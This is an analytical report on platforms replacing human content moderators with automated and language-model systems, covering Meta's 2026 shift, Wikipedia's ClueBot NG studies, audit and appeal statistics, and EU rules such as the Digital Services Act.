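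Facebook's results varied by type of content. It took action on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter of 2020, up from 9.6 million in the first, after extending its automation in several languages. Rosen (2020) acknowledged in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that Facebook relied heavily on people to review content involving suicide and self-injury or child exploitation. Actions on suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 over the same period, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). The number had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, so the decline began before the reviewers went home and must have had other causes too.

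Facebook also lost some of its ability to notice mistakes. It couldn't always offer appeals. It prioritized removing harmful posts over measuring how many remained, so it couldn't calculate the prevalence of violent content or nudity that quarter. A platform that loses its reviewers may therefore enforce its rules less well and be unable to measure the decline reliably.

The companies treated the arrangement as temporary. In April 2020, EFF had asked them to keep it temporary, be transparent about it and make appeals easy. Two EFF staff members later published an article titled *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026).

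### Meta's shift in 2026

Meta had been preparing the change for some time. It wrote in its May 2025 integrity report that language models were beginning to perform better than people in "select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025).

On March 19, 2026, it announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement during the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. Until then it had paid people at companies such as Accenture to review posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promised to use the new systems only after they had consistently done better than its existing methods, and gave several results from early tests:

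- One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
- Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80 percent.
- Views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7 percent.

These results are encouraging, but the improvements are given without baselines. A 60 percent fall in mistakes could mean a fall from 10 percent to 4, or from 1 percent to 0.4. The examples also suit machines well, so they are little evidence of whether software can recognise satire. For instance, software can combine a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile into a warning of a stolen account, although each change looks harmless to a person.

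In June, the Financial Times' *Meta looks to AI to review harmful content in cost-cutting drive* (2026) reported that Meta was speeding up its shift from human reviewers to AI. Language models had taken over about half of all requests for human review, and the company wanted them to handle more than 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's four sources said this could save billions of dollars a year, according to iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta denied that the purpose was to save money.

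Accounts of the Financial Times report differ on when the first half was replaced. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives 2025, but iFeng's summary and Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* say "this year". The report appeared on June 25, 2026, so the year is almost certainly 2026.

The 90 percent figure is a share of review requests for certain types of content. It doesn't mean that Meta will dismiss 90 percent of its reviewers, though the headline of Hutchinson's article suggests this. It also doesn't cover all moderation, because older software already removed many posts without a request for human review.

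Meta was planning deep job cuts across the company at the same time. In January, its executives had discussed Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, a plan for AI to do much of the daily work under the supervision of smaller teams. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026) describes scenarios in which two waves of cuts would shrink some teams by up to 60 percent. Meta laid off 10 percent of its employees in May but called off the second wave, planned for November. By then, staff were in revolt, and internal data suggested that AI agents weren't raising productivity as much as the company had hoped. Meta confirmed the plan but wouldn't say which units it covered, so the 60 percent figure may not apply to moderation.

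### The staff accounts

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the transition had been "a mess", according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the new systems often took down acceptable posts and had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder for users to reach anyone who could fix a wrong decision, even if they knew someone at the company.

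The Guardian's sources described "skeleton teams", but summaries differ on how small these are. Harrison Dupré writes that some have only two thirds or half of their former staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says that layoffs cut some teams by half or two thirds.

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. According to Key4biz's *Meta affida la moderazione dei social all'intelligenza artificiale*, the group's cases include accounts connected with Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during the election campaign and the US protest account No Kings just before the midterms.

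The increase justifies an investigation but doesn't measure Meta's error rate. The group can count only the takedowns it learns about, and it may be learning about more of them because it has become better known. Some of the accounts taken down may have broken the rules. The count also starts in January, before Meta's announcement, and includes decisions by people as well as machines. What employees report is similarly limited, because those who fear for their jobs hear more about the new system's failures than its ordinary successes.

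Meta denied any political bias and replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations.

### Judging the 13 percent

Meta's claim and the complaints could both be true. Suppose reviewers make 90 mistakes in English and 10 in Amharic, while a model makes 67 in English and 20 in Amharic on the same posts. The model makes 13 percent fewer mistakes in total but twice as many in Amharic. Unresolved complaints could also increase despite a moderate improvement on average, if the company has removed the people who used to deal with them.

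Meta gave the same two percentages to the Financial Times in June, from preliminary tests since March, and to the Guardian in November, as the result of its "latest tests". Between the two statements, it was replacing the model it used for moderation. It had used Google's Gemini but had told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The two models may have performed equally well, or the November statement may have repeated an old result.

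Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and checks accuracy, consistency and fairness before deployment. To let outsiders judge the result, it would have to publish at least the following:

- The model and the dates of the test.
- How it chose the posts, how many there were in each language, and what share broke the rules.
- Whether the people in the comparison were its experts or the contractors who did most of the work.
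- Who decided the right answers, and whether they could see what the model had answered.
- Wrong removals and missed violations as separate rates, for people and for the model, under each rule and in each language.
- The same rates in live use, including for posts that neither software nor users had flagged.

A fair test would also need a third figure, for reviewers working with the model's help. How the test's right answers were chosen matters because Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If the right answers came from similar decisions, the model would score well by repeating the reviewers' habits.

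Soon after the March announcement, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) urged Meta, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones and to audit actual performance regularly. They also thought the plan could reduce wrong removals, give users better explanations and improve moderation in languages that Meta had served badly.

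Without these figures, Meta's claim is plausible but unproven. Language models have beaten crowd workers and some trained annotators in other tests, so a 13 percent improvement over tired contractors would not be surprising. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the improvement extends to the cases its staff complained about.

### Newcomers who don't return

Even complete error rates would leave out some of the harm. When ClueBot NG undoes a good edit, its operators count one false positive, but the revert may be the first response the editor has ever had from Wikipedia.

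*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) studied how such responses affect new editors. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. One possible explanation was that later newcomers were worse or less committed, in which case more rejections would be a sign that quality control was working.

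To test this, the researchers looked at each newcomer's first edit session, a series of edits with less than an hour between them. They classed newcomers as "desirable" if their first edits showed that they were trying to contribute. A newcomer counted as surviving if they edited again between two and six months later. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how rejection and other features of the first session affected survival.

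The quality of Wikipedia's newcomers had hardly changed since the middle of its period of rapid growth. But editors and bots were rejecting more of the desirable newcomers' work, and fewer of these newcomers stayed. Newcomers whose work was rejected were more likely to leave, especially when the rejection came through an automated tool. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users got their first message from such a tool.

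This study was observational, so rejected newcomers may have differed from the others in ways the model didn't control for. ClueBot NG can't have started the decline, because it didn't exist until 2010. Still, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated as many of the tests as they could on hundreds of other wikis and also found that newcomers whose edits were rejected were less likely to stay.

A more accurate bot or a human approver may not solve the problem. A well-meaning newcomer can make a bad edit, so even a correct revert may drive away someone who would have learned. The automated tools in the study also included Huggle and Twinkle, which let a person remove an edit in a click or two and send a prewritten warning. Newcomers got much the same treatment from a person using these tools as from a bot. A note that explains the problem and names someone to ask might do more to keep newcomers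 than a lower false positive rate.

### The same mistake a million times

Error rates also don't measure how errors are distributed among users. For example, a platform might have a million acceptable posts, 10,000 of which contain a friendly greeting that sounds like an insult to outsiders. Reviewers who wrongly remove 1 percent of the posts at random take down 10,000, spread across all users. A model that always misreads the greeting and gets everything else right has the same error rate, but all the posts it wrongly removes come from people who use the greeting.

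Key4biz makes the general point that an automated system can repeat one misjudgement very quickly and on a huge scale. A reviewer who reads 800 posts a day can't do that, and another reviewer may well decide the next case differently.

Consistent errors are at least easier to correct. Once someone notices that the model misreads the greeting, the platform can fix the instruction and restore all 10,000 posts at once, whereas it could hardly find 10,000 scattered human mistakes. But only someone who knows the greeting would notice the error, and such people are often missing where the software is weakest.

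Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. But a model can produce decisions in a language without making them well. Even a mediocre model may be an improvement in a language for which Meta had hardly any reviewers, but it may be a step back in one where Meta is dismissing a competent team.

### Knowing how the rules work

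Reviewers also help to write the rules, even if that isn't in their job description. Google describes how YouTube introduced a new policy in 2022:

1. Its most experienced moderators tried to apply a draft of the guidelines.
2. If they did so accurately, hundreds of moderators with different languages and backgrounds tried too.
3. YouTube revised the wording until this larger group was about as accurate, which could take months.
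4. The results helped to train the software.
5. After the launch, managers met every week to discuss difficult decisions and adjust the guidelines.

A company without moderators would need another way to do nearly all of this. It could ask several models to apply a draft policy and check where they disagree, as CoPE's developers did with two wordings of a policy. But models with similar training may all accept a sentence that Indonesian or Brazilian moderators would have found ambiguous.

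Neumann and colleagues predicted that moderators who no longer apply the rules would lose this knowledge gradually, but layoffs remove it much faster. Meta plans to strengthen a specialised internal team while it cuts back on vendors, which might preserve the most important expertise. However, the employee's report of whole teams being disbanded suggests that some of it is already gone.

### Speed, consistency and fewer damaged workers

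Apart from cost, one argument for replacing reviewers is that a machine can act before anyone is harmed. ClueBot NG's median time to revert was five seconds, according to Halfaker and colleagues. According to Input, Mohan said that more than half of the 11 million videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020 had no views when they were removed. The Taiwan FactCheck Center puts the share at 44 percent, which is still a lot of harmful material that nobody saw. Mohan's argument is weaker for the acceptable videos among these unseen ones, because their owners lost their audience before anyone had watched.

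A single model also treats similar posts more consistently than a changing workforce of thousands does. In the Pakistani case, two Meta reviewers read the same post and reached opposite conclusions. Consistency makes the system more predictable for users and easier to test, though it is worth little if the model is consistently wrong.

The work also harms the reviewers themselves. Moderators for TikTok, YouTube and Meta have described watching beheadings, child sexual abuse and people being skinned alive. A moderator may have to watch such a video to the end to find the exact violation, while a casual viewer can scroll past. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), 140 former moderators at one consultancy had been diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Meta lets reviewers blur images or remove the colour, but an Australian study has questioned how much this helps.

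Meta wants AI to take on repetitive reviews of graphic content. Sparing people this work is probably the strongest reason to automate, but it may be harder than it sounds. In 2020, Facebook needed human reviewers most for graphic content. They couldn't safely review it at home, so the company began bringing a small number of them back into its offices, according to Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020). Current models are much better, but people still label disturbing material to train and test them.

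The reviewers also lose their jobs. RMIT reports that Meta abruptly ended a contract in February 2026, which left more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work, and that 720 people at a moderation and AI-training contractor in Dublin were at risk of losing their jobs. Seeing fewer violent videos benefits reviewers, but a company that mainly wanted to protect its workers could have moved them to other tasks first.

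### When the bot stopped instead

Wikipedia has had the opposite experience, temporarily losing an automated checker while its human reviewers remained. ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as natural experiments.

Geiger and Halfaker compared how quickly bots, people with tools such as Huggle, and people without tools reverted edits. While the bot was down, other editors and bots took over its work but were far slower, so edits that needed reverting stayed up for almost twice as long. A smaller share of the edits made during an outage was reverted at first, but those that needed reverting were eventually removed.

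The bot's main contribution was therefore speed. Without it, readers saw more vandalism, but the vandalism didn't build up permanently. The damage was limited because people were still patrolling Wikipedia, had the tools to find vandalism, and were in the habit of looking for it.

That may not last if a site relies on its bot for many years. Patrollers with less to do could gradually leave, which would make the next outage worse. The 2011 results also can't be used to predict what happens when people leave. A person can notice that nobody is catching obvious vandalism and start doing it, but a vandalism bot won't start judging whether sources are reliable when the editors who did so leave.

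### Withdrawing in stages

YouTube lost much of its human review within weeks and could return to the old system only because the withdrawal was temporary. A site that plans the withdrawal can find its mistakes while they are still small.

An organization can begin by running the program alongside its reviewers. Both decide the same cases, but the program's decisions have no effect and the reviewers don't see them. The trial should last long enough to include something unusual, such as an election or a change of rules, because a program that does well in a quiet month may do badly in a crisis.

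Next, the site can hand over one rule in one language at a time, starting where the program did clearly better and a wrong decision is easy to reverse. Even then, it should switch only some of the cases at first. If a random tenth goes to the program and the rest to reviewers, the site can compare their accuracy, which group of users complains more and, a few months later, in which group more users have stopped posting. Random assignment would let the site measure the effect of automated rejection, which Halfaker and colleagues could only estimate from past data.

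Once the program decides most cases, people have to keep checking random samples of its work, including one of only removed posts. If 90 percent of the removals in a sample of 1,000 are correct, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

Finding missed violations requires a second sample, drawn from everything users see, including posts that nothing has flagged. Facebook uses such a sample to estimate how often users see violating content. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reported that 10 to 11 of every 10,000 content views on Facebook were of hate speech. YouTube publishes a similar estimate for all violations.

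Such samples need to be large. If about 10 of every 10,000 views are of violating posts, a sample of 10,000 views could easily include anywhere from 5 to 18 by chance, so a 50 percent increase might go unnoticed. With 100,000 views, chance variation shrinks to about plus or minus 20 percent. As in the test before launch, the site can sample suspicious posts more heavily if it reweights the results, and the auditors shouldn't see what the program decided.

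The site should also decide in advance which results will send cases back to reviewers. Suppose 10 percent of removals are normally wrong, and auditors check 400 a week in each language. They would expect to find about 40 mistakes. If reviewers take over when auditors find more than 60, a language whose error rate hasn't changed will be sent back to them by chance about one week in 1,000. If the true rate doubles to 20 percent, the audit will almost certainly detect it within a week. Meta promises to monitor its models continuously and adjust them if problems arise, but it hasn't named an error rate at which people would take over again.

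Appeals are a useful warning but a poor substitute for such a limit, because they arrive late and their number can fall while errors rise. In the second quarter of 2020, for example, Facebook received far fewer appeals because it often couldn't offer them.

These limits work only if there are people to take the cases back. A site with 80,000 cases to review a day needs 100 reviewers if each handles 800. Suppose it automates 90 percent of the work and keeps only 10 reviewers. If an audit then shows that the program is failing on a rule that accounts for a quarter of all cases, the site needs 25 reviewers for that rule alone. It would have to leave the faulty program running, stop enforcing the rule, or hire and train new reviewers in a hurry. YouTube had roughly 10,000 reviewers to call back in 2020, but a company that has let its vendors' contracts lapse may have none.

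The site therefore needs a reserve of reviewers, on staff or under contract, until the program has performed well through several rule changes and at least one crisis. These reviewers should spend part of their time on ordinary cases as well as audits. This keeps them in practice and gives the site new labels that don't come from the program being checked.

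## Who answers for errors when no person decided

A reserve of reviewers lets a site take cases back from a failing program, but it doesn't help a user whose post the program has already wrongly removed. Answering for that error involves four tasks:

- explaining the decision
- reversing it
- bearing the cost
- changing the rule or the system so that the error doesn't recur

An organisation can reverse an error without making up for the harm or preventing the same error from happening again. If a company restores a post three months late, the user has still gone three months without it, and the program may remove a similar post the next day.

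### One wrongly removed photo

Suppose a nurse in Belgium posts a photo that shows how to check a breast for lumps. The platform's nudity rule allows such photos for health education, but the platform removes this one.

If the platform has reviewers, one of them might look at the photo for a few seconds, miss the caption and remove the photo. The nurse complains, and a second reviewer reads the caption and restores the photo the next day. After several similar complaints, a manager adds an example to the guidelines.

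On a platform without reviewers, a model removes a photo and then handles the complaint, without anyone at the company learning of the photo. The model has the same photo, caption and instructions as before, so it will probably make the same decision.

| Task | With reviewers | Without reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | The first reviewer may not have recorded a reason | The model can always give a reason, but perhaps not the real one |
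| Reversing | A second person may see what the first missed | The same model tends to repeat its mistake |
| Bearing the cost | The nurse loses a day's audience | The nurse loses the whole audience |
| Learning | Staff may notice a pattern | Nobody notices unless someone checks samples |

The platform without reviewers does worst at reversing errors and learning from them. It may explain them no worse than the platform with reviewers, since Meta once couldn't say why two of its reviewers had wrongly removed a post. Neither platform compensates the nurse. Using a different model to handle complaints would help if it made different mistakes from the first. Letting the nurse explain what the photo is for would also help.

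Human review doesn't guarantee that a wrong decision gets reversed. In the summer of 2026, the chat service Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts since May. Its software compares uploads with known harmful material and sometimes mistakes innocent images for a match. According to Discord's statement, reproduced in donn's *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, the software should only have paused uploads while an employee checked the match. A bug banned the accounts instead. When employees cleared the accounts, the bug kept the bans in place.

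The employees had made the right decision, but it had no effect. Checkstep, which sells moderation software, points out that nobody noticed for two months.

### What EU law requires

Most of the relevant EU rules are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Vargas Penagos examined when EU law requires a person to be involved and found that, in most cases, a platform may let software remove posts by itself. The platform usually has to involve a person only when a user complains.

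| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Platforms give users clear reasons for a restriction and say whether they used automation |
| DSA, Article 15 | Platforms publish reports that include the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems |
| DSA, Article 20 | Users can complain free of charge for six months, and software alone may not decide the complaint |
| GDPR (data protection law), Article 22 | Software alone may not make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions |
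| Copyright Directive, Article 17 | People review disputed copyright removals |
| Terrorist content regulation, Article 5 | People oversee and verify automated tools against terrorist content |
| European Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | News outlets get reasons before a large platform restricts their content, and normally 24 hours to respond |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Publishers disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, with an exception for text under human editorial responsibility |

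Article 22 of the GDPR seems to rule out automated moderation, and the EU's top court reads it broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that an automated credit score is itself a decision if the final outcome depends heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule by having a clerk always follow the score, and a platform probably can't do so by having a reviewer approve every removal a model proposes.

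But Article 22 allows automated decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Vargas Penagos argues that the DSA provides both the authorisation and the safeguards, including the right to complain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 while keeping this exception.

The DSA is less clear about how much a person must do when a user complains. Platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" (as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) and not by automated means alone. Griffin and Stallman argued on Verfassungsblog (2024) that this wording could allow staff to supervise the system without examining every complaint.

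Griffin and Stallman also warn that reading every complaint could require an enormous investment. Based on the published numbers, a large platform could probably manage it. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the platforms' own reports. At five minutes each, that would take about 1.3 million hours, or roughly 1,300 employees working full-time for those six months. Finding enough people to cover all the EU's languages might be harder than paying them.

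Under the AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date.

A newspaper would therefore have to label AI-written reports unless an editor checked them before publication. The exception makes sense if readers gain more from having someone to hold responsible than from a label. But it doesn't say how careful the check must be, so it gives publishers a reason to add an editor who barely glances at each draft.

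### What the platforms actually publish

The duties to give reasons and report error rates are useful only if the information is reliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first reports that eight large social platforms published in a common EU format against 630 million statements of reasons in the EU's public database, all from the second half of 2025.

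Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their statements as fully automated. X labelled almost all of its statements as not automated, although it had supposedly made nearly all of those decisions on the day the content appeared. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content but entered only about 170,000 in the database. These labels aren't a reliable way to tell whether a person ever looked at a post.

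The published error rates are also hard to interpret:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's recall figure appears to mean that its software misses nearly every violation. The software can still be 98.9 percent accurate because violations are rare. But YouTube may have calculated recall differently from the others, in which case the numbers aren't comparable despite their common format.

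Very large platforms are supposed to report these figures for each official EU language. Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24, and X for only seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported them by country, which can hide problems with minority languages. If a model often misclassifies Hungarian posts in Slovakia, for example, Slovakia's average may barely change.

So far the penalties have concerned other duties. The Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million, on X in December 2025. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* lists breaches that include misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive, but none that concern statements of reasons or the handling of complaints.

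### How often appeals succeed

Users in the EU challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the second half of 2025, the very large platforms that reported results, which include online shops, reversed 39 percent of challenged decisions. The share was 10 percent at YouTube, 46 percent at TikTok and 93.5 percent at the fashion retailer SHEIN.

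Like YouTube's appeal figures for 2020, these figures aren't error rates. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 300 of them wrongly. People appeal a fifth of the wrongful removals and 1 percent of the rest, which makes 60 justified appeals and 97 unjustified ones. If the platform decides them all correctly, 38 percent of appeals succeed, although only 3 percent of the removals were wrong. The other 240 wrongly removed posts stay down because nobody appealed.

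Appeals can still serve as a check on published error rates. In six months, TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative and reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, or about 2.8 reversals for every 100 actions. That is more than the 2.4 mistakes per 100 that its published precision of 97.6 percent implies, even though the reversals leave out everyone who never complained.

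The two figures don't cover exactly the same decisions. Some complaints come from people whose reports TikTok rejected, and some reversals are only partial. But a regulator could reasonably ask TikTok to explain the difference.

A user who loses a complaint can go to an independent dispute body. Users took only about one dispute to these bodies for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided in the second half of 2025. The platforms lost 85.5 percent of the disputes that reached a decision, but they probably lost many of these without anyone examining the post.

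The figures from one dispute body show why. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the Centre may decide for the user by default if a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days. Its decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 were:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Centre saw the content and overruled the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
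| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88 percent of these disputes, but only 59 percent of those in which the Centre saw the content, which is still a high share. Those cases include complaints about posts that platforms had left up, where the Centre overruled the platform 63 percent of the time. A platform that runs a system without reviewers has to answer for the threats it misses as well as the photos it wrongly removes.

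Winning a dispute may not change much. The Centre takes 65 days on average, its decisions aren't binding, and platforms don't consistently tell it whether they have complied. A Czech photographer who disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025 got the photo back in March. For news, a delay like that is as bad as a refusal, because news is "a perishable commodity", as Vargas Penagos quotes the European Court of Human Rights.

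Independent review works worst for suspended accounts, where users have the most to lose. By March 2026, people had sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, of which over 5,000 were within its scope. The platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of these cases, and in some of the others they said they couldn't find it. The Centre overruled about a third of the suspensions it could examine, so most of these were justified, but nobody outside the platforms can tell whether the thousands of others were.

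### Who never appeals

Most people who could object to an automated decision don't. YouTube's Content ID system compares videos with copyrighted works and lets copyright owners block matching videos or take the advertising revenue from them. It processed 2.5 billion claims in 2025, almost all of them automated, and uploaders disputed 0.51 percent, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders won two thirds of those disputes.

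Many uploaders presumably accepted a claim because it was correct. Uploaders can also win disputes over correct claims, because owners often drop a claim or don't reply in time. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed manual claims about twice as often as automated ones that year. Automation therefore doesn't necessarily provoke more objections, although people may be making the harder claims by hand.

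Published figures count complaints, so they don't show which groups stay silent. There are some likely obstacles:

- Appeals Centre Europe accepts forms in seven languages, so a Greek or Hungarian speaker has to write in a foreign one.
- A new user may find the procedure daunting, like the Wikipedia newcomer who gave up on reporting a mistake by ClueBot NG.
- People who complain too often can lose the right to complain. In six months YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", more than one for every five complaints it decided.

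When few wronged users appeal, bad moderation can look good. In the example with 10,000 removals, suppose another language has the same 300 wrong removals, but only 5 percent of those users appeal. The platform then gets 15 justified appeals and the same 97 unjustified ones, so 13 percent of appeals succeed instead of 38 percent. A manager who compares the two languages might conclude that the model works better in the second and move staff to the first.

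### People who are there to take the blame

Even when a person must approve every decision, that person may have little control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The Observer lists the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car as examples.

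A content reviewer can end up in the same position. Suppose a model proposes removals and a reviewer has to approve or reject 100 an hour. If the removal of the nurse's photo causes a scandal, the company can truthfully say that an employee approved it. But the reviewer didn't choose the model, the threshold or the pace. At Discord, a user who knew that an employee checks every match would naturally have blamed that employee for the ban, even though the employee had cleared the account.

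In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and makes a broader case against mandatory approval. Green argues that people often can't do what the policies expect of them, partly because of automation bias, and that the requirement makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can defend a doubtful program by pointing to the official who signs off on its decisions, and so avoid asking whether it should use the program at all.

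Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before adopting a program, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and give the public a chance to review the plan. This is harder to apply to a social platform, which doesn't answer to voters, but a regulator could demand the same evidence.

These are strong arguments against approval steps that exist mainly for show. They are weaker against reviewers who have enough time and the authority to overrule the machine, especially if the site has planted errors and found that the reviewers catch them. Removing a powerless reviewer takes away a convenient scapegoat, but it doesn't give the nurse anyone to complain to.

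### Accountability without a reviewer for every case

A site could give the four tasks to other people and institutions. Whether that is enough depends on how well four arrangements work in practice.

A named operator can explain the system and change it. ClueBot NG's operators, for example, answered complaints on Wikipedia and made the bot more cautious. A platform could name a manager for each rule and language who has the power to switch the program off. Without that power, the manager would be another person blamed for errors they couldn't control. Even on Wikipedia, a named operator is little help to newcomers who don't know where to complain.

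Audits can find errors that nobody reports. The DSA already requires very large platforms to have a yearly independent audit, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 21 platforms and two search engines. To replace reviewers, an audit would have to examine decisions as well as procedures. Some useful tests are simple. For example, Discord could have counted the accounts that were still banned after its employees had cleared them. That number should have been zero, so a daily count would have revealed the bug almost immediately.

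Compensation would shift the loss from the user to the company. The DSA lets users seek damages for losses caused by a platform's breach of its duties, but an honest mistake isn't necessarily a breach, and few people would sue over one photo. A fixed payment for each successful appeal would be more practical, and would also correct a company's tendency to ignore harm to users when it sets its thresholds.

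To bear the full cost of its wrong removals, a platform would have to pay each successful claimant more than the harm done, because most victims never claim. If a wrong removal does $4 of harm and one in five victims wins an appeal, the payment would have to be $20. But payments would attract unfounded claims and give the platform a reason to reject valid ones, so someone else would have to judge them. Payments would also encourage the platform to leave violations up, unless it had to pay for those too.

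An appeal is the most important of the four arrangements because it is the only one that gives a particular user their post back. Someone, or at least something, other than the model that made the mistake must review it, and the user must be able to add context. The platform must keep the content so that an outsider can examine it, and must carry out the decision. The Appeals Centre's figures and the Discord bans show that large platforms don't yet reliably meet even the last two conditions.

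In July 2026, EFF made eight recommendations for automated moderation:

1. Companies should use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them.
2. They should disclose when and how automation affects decisions.
3. They should regularly audit their systems for bias, especially in less-resourced languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones.
4. Users should be able to appeal and provide context, and human moderators should decide appeals promptly.
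5. Companies should regularly assess how their moderation affects human rights and publish the results.
6. They should audit outside vendors against the same principles.
7. Lawmakers should avoid laws that require automated moderation, openly or in effect.
8. Policymakers should not dictate technical design to favour or disfavour particular expression.

The fourth recommendation would require a person to decide every appeal, which is more than the DSA requires as Griffin and Stallman read it. The seventh is relevant to the EU's terrorist content regulation, which normally gives platforms one hour to remove such content after an order from the authorities. Critics say this deadline pushes platforms towards automation, even though the regulation calls for human verification.

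EFF's first recommendation is the hardest to reconcile with large-scale automation. According to leaked Meta documents that EFF cites in support, the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time. The figure is several years old and current models are much better, but EFF says that researchers in the region still see overzealous removals and that ways to get them corrected "have all but collapsed".

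If a platform met the other demands on companies, there would be little reason for a person to check every spam removal as well, because a wrong removal would do the user little harm and an appeal would soon correct it. But a suspended account can deprive the user of income and years of photos and messages, and outsiders are seldom allowed to see the evidence. Until they are, a person with the authority to reject a suspension should review it before it takes effect, or immediately afterwards if waiting would be dangerous.
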